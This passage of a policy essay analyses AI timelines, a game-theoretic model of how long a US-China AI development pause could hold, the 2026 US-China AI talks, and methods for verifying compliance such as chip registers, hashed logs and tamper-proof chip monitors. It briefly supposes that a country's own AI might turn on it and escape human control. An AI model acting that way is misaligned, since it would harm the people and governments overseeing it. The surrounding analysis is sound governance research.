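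Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more sceptical. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He puts the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI research in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's dates have probably moved closer too. In April 2025, he and a colleague expected AI that could match people generally to arrive in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

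### Why informed people differ

Erdil traces the disagreement to the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which a company's chips and data stay roughly fixed but its AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently. The improved systems then find further improvements, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to consider it likely. Kokotajlo expects the loop to start once AI can do all the research, and to remove many of AI systems' remaining weaknesses as it continues.

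Cotra's arithmetic shows why METR's finding is not conclusive. Progress depends on better methods and more training compute. To double the overall pace through methods alone, a company has to improve its methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, the researchers have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

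If the next models speed researchers up even more, progress could compound, and Cotra calculates that on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. In the same calculation, however, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress, because experiments still need chips and good ideas become harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

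People also disagree about whether faster coding means faster research. In a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one participant said that AI lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. Another pointed out that if a team spends half its time on non-coding work that AI cannot help with, even instant coding can at most double its output. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he saw nothing like the acceleration Patel described. Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models' limited ability to learn holds back their productivity.

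METR's work is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence about how long the speed-up will keep growing. 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, though nobody has shown that it is the most likely date. Even a government that accepted Erdil's estimate would face a 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive progress within three years.

### How long a pause could hold

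Even if two rivals agree to stop in time, each has to worry that the other will carry on in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag. This is because the follower gets most of its early progress, 81 percent in the model, by picking up the leader's methods, and there is less left to pick up as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time in months is

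T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. When copying contributes about four times as much as own research at the start, T is roughly double the lag.

Suppose both countries now pause but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that extra chips bring diminishing returns, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. It reaches the leader's frozen position in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the gap between the countries hasn't changed.

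The response window is how long the leader has to act before the secret advance becomes decisive. It equals the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example.

Monitoring has to detect cheating within that window often enough that neither country expects to gain by it. In the example, each country values a pause that both sides keep at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0, in arbitrary units. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both return to the race. Successful cheating is therefore worth 0.7 more than the pause and 2.2 more than being caught. A country no longer expects to gain by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

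If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 percent, mw must be at least 0.383. If the window is half as long, monitoring must produce twice as many findings a month to keep the same chance.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest monitoring that still deters (average months to a finding) |
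|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. In Gan's example, that amount pays for monitoring that takes 18 months on average to expose a secret project. Monitoring at that speed deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months, and the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, faster monitoring could still deter cheating, but at least one country would rather race than pay for it.

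If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8. Only 4.2 of the planned 36 months would then remain, and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. The countries never agree to pause if monitoring costs twice as much.

Plan A's second pause would last five years, far beyond either date. Gan suggests extending a pause by also requiring both countries to do the same safety research. This makes the pause more valuable to them and moves the limit from month 18.9 to 25.5. Tom Davidson's proposal to stop building data centres would extend a pause even longer in this model, because the response window shrinks only as compute grows.

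In the model, the leader also has a reason to keep its rival short of chips. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost of monitoring the pause could never begin. The export controls that Amodei supports would therefore lengthen the response window.

### What Gan assumed

The dates depend on inputs that Gan took from a scenario or chose as illustrations:

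- The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, as does the assumption that AI would take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.
- Gan assumed the rate at which compute grows and how much extra research it makes possible.
- Gan also chose the values each country places on the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides how much governments value survival and control.
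- The leader's own secret advance would take a fixed twelve months to become decisive.

Changing these inputs can change the limit considerably. If compute doubled every three months, or if the leader needed two months to restart, the pause would hold only until month 10.9. If growing compute also helped the leader advance faster in secret, the limit could fall to month 12.4. However, extending the 18 months of AI progress to 36 would barely change the limit.

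The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader would be decisive. Under Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. If only building that AI first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

How long a pause can hold also depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. The AI Futures Project's example implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With a risk that high, the leading country would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

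A pause becomes harder to police if the countries keep adding chips. This result is more dependable than the month 18.9 figure, which is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. Negotiators could respond to the growing difficulty by limiting new chips or by making inspections more frequent as the pause goes on.

### The forecasts beside two, five and ten years

Suppose talks open in January 2027. In the early forecast, AI does its own research by the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. In the late one, full automation arrives at the start of 2040, close to Erdil's median. These are different milestones, so the table gives only a rough sense of the range.

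| Time until checks work | Checks begin | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2029 | 1 year late | 11 years early |
| 5 years | January 2032 | 4 years late | 8 years early |
| 10 years | January 2037 | 9 years late | 3 years early |

On the early forecast, even a regime that takes two years to set up would come too late, and none of the nine well-known regimes had working checks in under five years. On the late forecast, all three timelines are short enough. But the assumed starting date is optimistic. If serious talks had to wait until Trump leaves office in January 2029, every timeline would end two years later, and the ten-year one would leave only a year to spare.

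A pause can also come too soon. Erdil thinks it is too early for one now, and Gan's model gives a possible reason. If both countries keep adding chips, the months in which they can trust each other may run out before the most dangerous systems are close.

Rules that miss the early date could still reduce misuse and restrain later systems. AI that automates research would not yet be superintelligence, and the time between the two is very uncertain. Gan cites forecasts by Lifland and colleagues for a similar interval, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Their median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but they also give a one in ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years on the lowest estimate, or 15.5 years on the highest. If progress were that slow, a regime that took five years to set up could miss the first milestone and still be working before the second.

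## Whether the United States and China would agree and comply

A treaty would do little about loss of control unless the United States and China both joined and complied with it. Whether they would do so depends largely on how dangerous each thinks the AI race is and how easily each could catch the other cheating.

### When racing pays

The payoffs in Gan's model of a pause combine the chance of survival, the benefit of controlling the most powerful AI and the cost of developing it. Each pair in the table gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

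| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

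The payoff from racing depends on how dangerous racing is. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Survival is worth 1, sole control of AI is worth another 4, and racing subtracts 0.8, so a country that races alone expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. If one country racing alone is instead as dangerous as both racing, because nobody knows how to control the AI it is building, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in both cases and the payoff from racing alone falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2.

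| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **US races** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country now does better by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, each has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before holding back is the better choice. The situation changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust when the risk of racing alone passes 34 percent.

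Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, points out that this could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change Washington's mind, as in the second table, or that Washington would race regardless, as in the first.

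### Detection, penalties and beliefs

Monitoring can turn the first game into the second without changing anyone's view of the danger. A cheater caught in time gets only the 1.0 payoff of an open race, so a 50 percent chance of timely detection lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.1, below the 2.5 from keeping the agreement. The payoff for a country that complies while the other cheats also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8, because it can sometimes restart in time. Each country then does better by complying if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will comply.

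The penalty matters as well. The worse off a cheater is after detection, the less often monitoring has to succeed:

| Payoff to a cheater after detection | Chance of detection that removes the gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (keeps much of its advance) | 58 percent |
| 1.0 (open race) | 32 percent |
| 0 (open race and sanctions) | 22 percent |
| −1 (open race and severe sanctions) | 17 percent |

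Penalties on this scale would be hard to impose on either country, since each can retaliate and has a veto in the Security Council. The threshold is also a low standard of safety, because at 32 percent a country that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three. A government that thought a single secret advance could be fatal would want much better odds. Gan finds that even with adequate monitoring, a race in which both sides expect the worst remains a stable outcome.

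Each country's choice depends on how much it values control of AI, as well as how dangerous it thinks AI is. If each valued control at 2 instead of 4, racing alone would be worth no more than mutual restraint, even at the original 20 percent risk. Trump sees a large prize for winning and little danger, which leads to a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence would see much less to win. But one cautious government is not enough, because if Washington feared catastrophe and thought Beijing did not, it would expect Beijing to cheat.

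These figures illustrate the logic and do not measure what either government wants. They also leave out a cost that has wrecked real negotiations.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely limit their arms because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons, for example, can also show an enemy how to attack the base. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete on this account, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

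Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

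Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

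Between the world wars, France wanted arms inspections to ensure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The INF Treaty, which allowed on-site inspections, became possible once the American and Soviet governments judged that inspections would reveal less than they had feared.

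Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, but the arms races in them account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not minor.

They expect it to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work, when the state is secretive, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Frontier AI has most of these features. A company can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a forbidden model, and governments do not want to give up the civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, see this dilemma in almost all technology. An inspector who looked closely at a training run might learn the methods or find a way to steal the model. China's government would probably have more political secrets to protect, and American companies more commercial ones.

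The theory also suggests which agreements would be easier. Coe and Vaynman note that nuclear material is produced in a few large plants, so inspectors can monitor its production less intrusively than the work of turning it into a bomb. By analogy, monitoring a limit on data centres would be less intrusive than monitoring a ban on research. They add that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching under a ban than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few secret weapons matter more when nobody else has any. For the same reason, limiting the pace of AI development might need less monitoring than halting it, provided a small violation could not grow into a large advantage.

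### The talks of 2026

According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

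The presidents met again at the White House four days later. Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

After the meeting, each government published a short account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost word for word. The countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

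The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The ambiguity would matter in a treaty, where "superintelligence" could cover every chatbot or only systems that do not yet exist. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what one government would have to tell the other.

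Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days after that speech, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

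Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

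Bessent described a narrower agreement, on military AI, and his description changed within one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These promises are very different, because the second would allow an AI system to choose individual targets once a person had approved the campaign.

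Neither government published this understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Without a text, one side could not show that the other had violated the agreement.

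The United States and China have quickly made some progress since May, but nothing they have announced would stop or slow the training of any model. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What China proposes

China argues for more international governance of AI than Trump does, but for fewer restrictions on who can have the technology. In September, Fu Cong warned the Security Council about cliques and digital hegemony and urged countries to promote open-source models, ABC News reported. Most leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download.

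In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 member countries include no major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to developing countries to share AI, so that they don't have to depend on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". At the launch, Xi called for openness but also for "secure and controllable" AI. Some experts took this as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they became a security problem.

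The clearest Chinese terms for a bilateral deal come from an article that China Central Television, the state broadcaster, posted before the September talks. It set two conditions. The countries should distinguish security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The article also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could cause serious harm. Many observers took the article as a signal from the government, but it was not an official offer.

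On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

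The draft suggests that Beijing could enforce limits on its developers if it wanted to. But the draft would not limit what they may build at home, and its lighter treatment of open models could allow the kind of release that worries American officials.

### Whether Beijing wants safety or time to catch up

The Center for American Progress urged Washington to discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing at the September talks. It argues that the two governments do not need to trust each other as long as both understand the danger. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can manage its own companies, so it has reason to worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. The think tank cites no Chinese official who expressed this worry, but the worry is consistent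 with the broadcaster's attack on Anthropic in the same article.

It recommended five outcomes for the talks. By the end of November, the governments had agreed to one of them, an emergency channel. They had also begun regular meetings, similar to those it recommended, but had not announced that the pace of AI was on the agenda. They had not defined a "genuine security threat", promised to publish research on controlling AI, or issued a joint presidential statement on loss of control.

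Sceptics think China mainly wants to narrow the American lead. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to overturn the stability that the United States tries to preserve. He is writing about weapons in general, but the record on AI gives his view some support. Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, and slower progress at the frontier would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

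Most of this evidence fits either motive. A government that sincerely feared American AI would also want chips and a slowdown in American development. Beijing could give stronger evidence of sincerity by accepting restrictions on itself, such as limits on its own open models or foreign inspectors in its data centres. Washington has not offered to admit Chinese inspectors either.

A selfish motive would not rule out an agreement, but the more of its lead the United States tried to keep, the less reason China would have to comply. The payoffs above are based on each country having an even chance of ending up in control of AI. If the American chance were 80 percent and a pause preserved it, mutual restraint would be worth 3.6 to the United States and only 1.4 to China in Gan's formula, while a successful secret advance would still bring China 3.2. Monitoring would then have to catch Chinese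 cheating about 61 percent of the time, instead of 32 percent, to remove China's incentive to cheat.

The Center for American Progress is therefore right that the benefits of talking outweigh the small drawbacks, and its proposal to share safety research could help even if China shared nothing in return. The sceptics' doubts are a stronger objection to a deal that relies on China's promises than to one that lets each side detect the other's violations.

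### The Senate and the president

Even if the two presidents agreed on a treaty, the US Constitution would require the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. An agreement that is not formally a treaty could avoid the two-thirds vote.

Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, would still need Republican votes to approve a treaty. They also cannot start the process, because the president negotiates treaties, decides whether to send them to the Senate, and can decline to ratify them even after the Senate consents. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

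Congress could indirectly help a future agreement by passing rules for American companies, which would meet the Chinese broadcaster's second condition. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of it. The administration has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But a public law would be better evidence, because the federal rules for releasing models are secret and Beijing cannot easily tell what they require. Congress could also make a deal harder by writing chip restrictions into law, which would leave the president less to offer in negotiations.

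In September Trump rejected global control of AI and wanted no new guardrails with China, but in November he said the two countries needed some. He has not proposed a treaty, and his government still wants American companies to stay ahead. Xi faces no comparable vote at home, although Korula's figures on environmental treaties give little reason to expect one-party governments to ratify faster. Xi also has to consider whether American commitments will last, since the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

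## Whether compliance could be checked soon enough

In Gan's example, rivals deter each other from cheating only if monitoring has at least about a one-in-three chance of exposing a secret project in time. Whether real inspectors could meet that threshold depends on which rules they have to check and how long they have had to prepare. They could probably start counting chips within a year of a serious decision to do so. Confirming what the chips compute would take longer, and nobody has a reliable way to check for forbidden research.

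### What inspectors would need to check

An agreement could set rules for chips, data centres, training runs or research. The rules get harder to check in roughly that order. Inspectors can count chips, but to check a training run they must find out what the chips are being used for. Research may need only a few people and a small computer.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, gives two reasons to concentrate on compute. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of it, and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), notes that fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips. These factories depend on specialised machines that few companies can build, so inspectors could probably prevent secret chip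 production for years.

Nuclear inspectors have advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and a missile has one purpose. An AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find. Even an inspector standing next to a chip cannot tell by looking whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because both use the same basic arithmetic.

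AI is easier to inspect in other ways. A missile can sit unused in a tunnel and still be a threat, whereas a data centre has to run, which takes electricity and produces heat. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo points out that a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm it, but its own AI might turn on it. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, though inspectors could not rely on that.

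### How long each method would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each method. They assumed worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and called their assumptions "very optimistic". They made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. The table shows the main estimates.

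| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Declarations that conflict with sales records or inspections | Chips that nobody declared or sold openly | Under 1 year |
| Chip counts on site | Missing or extra chips | Unknown sites, and what the chips compute | Under 1 year |
| Guarded gates at data centres | Chips going in or out | What the chips compute | Under 2 years |
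| Satellite and thermal imaging | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and whether a site is used for AI | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between chips | Wiring that would allow a large training run | Smaller training runs | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | Changes in what the chips are doing | Work that resembles the approved pattern | Under 2 years |
| Repeating samples of logged work | False logs | Work on undeclared chips | 1–5 years |
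| Timing signals to locate chips | Chips that have moved to another region | Exact locations | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors on chips | Forbidden work | Chips without a monitor | 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Small, loyal groups | Under 1 year |

### Finding and counting the chips

Every owner would declare its AI chips and their locations to a register, which would be updated after each sale. The software is simple, but millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. The register could begin with data centres that use more than a megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of sites worldwide are that large, and most have few AI chips or none. Moving the AI chips to fewer buildings would reduce the work, and companies could still own them and use them remotely.

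Inspectors would visit declared sites and check a random sample of chips against the register. Between visits, cameras could watch the chips and guards could search whatever passed through the gates. The START treaty had rules for such continuous monitoring at missile plants. New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can start at the factory.

All this depends on the inspected country's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need no access, some access or special hardware. Satellites need no access, so countries could use them before any agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several layers of checking.

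Satellites can show a large building going up and the steady heat of computers running day and night, but they do not reliably distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Electricity records can help, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But AI chips have been getting about 1.6 times as efficient each year, and at that rate the same computing would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

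Scher and Thiergart think searching for undeclared buildings might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. For smaller sites, they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory.

### Checking that a data centre only runs existing models

A shutdown is the easiest thing to confirm, because a data centre that is switched off stops drawing power. Shutting one down might be enough in an emergency, but hospitals and businesses may depend on the models it runs. An agreement that allowed existing models to keep working would need a way to distinguish running a model from training one.

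One method is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Answering questions in text takes a much smaller group, and little data goes in or out. Inspectors could therefore require fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They could check the wiring without reading any code. But slow connections might also block permitted uses that involve images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around the limit.

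The method also works better for enforcing a high limit on training than a low one. An H100 running at full speed performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 128 of them would take 25 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but three months to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴.

Inspectors could also read the code once, record how much power the chips use while running an approved model, and then monitor only power use. If the pattern changed, they would return to check the code.

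Rerunning the work gives inspectors much more detail. The operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun small samples on a computer both countries trust and check whether the results match. They then add up the confirmed work and check that the remaining computing time is too short for a forbidden training run. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator could honestly log 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, a difference of five times the MIRI draft's ceiling.

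*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a version that operators could add to existing data centres:

1. Simple devices on the network cables turn passing data into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal what the data was.
2. The inspecting country receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
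3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed computer.
4. That computer checks the data and releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Random checks can be effective because a cheater has to escape all of them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that inspectors check one record in a thousand and recognise any violation they see. If a forbidden project creates *n* records, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 records and more than 99 percent for 5,000. But the formula only applies to records from monitored chips.

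### Features built into chips

Chips could also help report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. Each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

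A more ambitious design puts a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does or block forbidden work, and regulators could update its rules remotely without knowing where the chip was. Engineers might develop a version for existing chips in one to two years, and would need about another year to manufacture and fit it. New chips would take longer, because a new design takes more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. Each country would also have to be convinced that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

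Similar security features could let one country test another's model without seeing its inner workings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that proving the tested model was the one in use would take one to four years. Proving that the test had revealed everything the model could do is a scientific problem, and it is unclear when it will be solved. Plan A's limit on capabilities would depend on such tests much more than a limit on compute would.

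### Checking research

Whistleblowers and interviews can expose a secret project even when inspectors don't know where its chips are, and neither requires new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects as a result. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff.

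Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on some AI research, without deciding which research to ban:

- Eight concern secret projects. They include spying, international search warrants and sting operations, as well as whistleblowers and interviews.
- Twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, as nuclear safety inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI could search the company's code for forbidden work.
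- Five concern the use of known chips, for example by reviewing training code for unfamiliar methods.
- Three try to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research themselves.

Five of the 28 measures would make violations less likely without detecting them. Of the rest, whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to introduce. Most checks on how chips are used would first need substantial research.

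The main difficulty is that AI research can require very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so much of this work could have been done within that limit.

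An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, and testing it at full size takes far more chips. If inspectors reviewed all large training runs on known chips, a secret group would struggle to use its discoveries in those runs. The threat of prison would also discourage most researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

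Compliance would become harder to check once AI can do the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so there would be fewer researchers to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. If AI takes over research as early as Kokotajlo's group expects, the checks on research that governments could introduce soonest may not stay useful for long.

### Where the estimates disagree

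Plan A's figures are more optimistic than most. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox add that about 99 percent of the world's AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

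Others expect it to take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report whose corresponding author is Ben Harack, concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart allow up to five years for the more secure methods. The working draft on network devices sets more ambitious design goals, with installation taking weeks or months and costing less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these goals.

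Some of the disagreement is about what "ready" means. A government can send inspectors to count chips long before engineers have finished a device that resists attack by another government. Scher and Thiergart think a country that made the work a priority could have minimal versions of these checks in months and more robust ones in a few years. Building a secure system across most of the world's AI data centres within two years therefore looks possible only if almost everything goes well. Friedman reports that the Plan A team itself judged that core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule.

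The share of chips that inspectors would miss is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes the estimate in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a project member. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the rules competently.

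Although the percentage is small, the median estimate of hidden chips is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. At full speed, they could reach California's computing threshold for a frontier model in less than a day. The project's members estimate that a hidden stock would take more than a decade to become decisive, but this is tentative because they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

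### Hidden sites and more efficient algorithms

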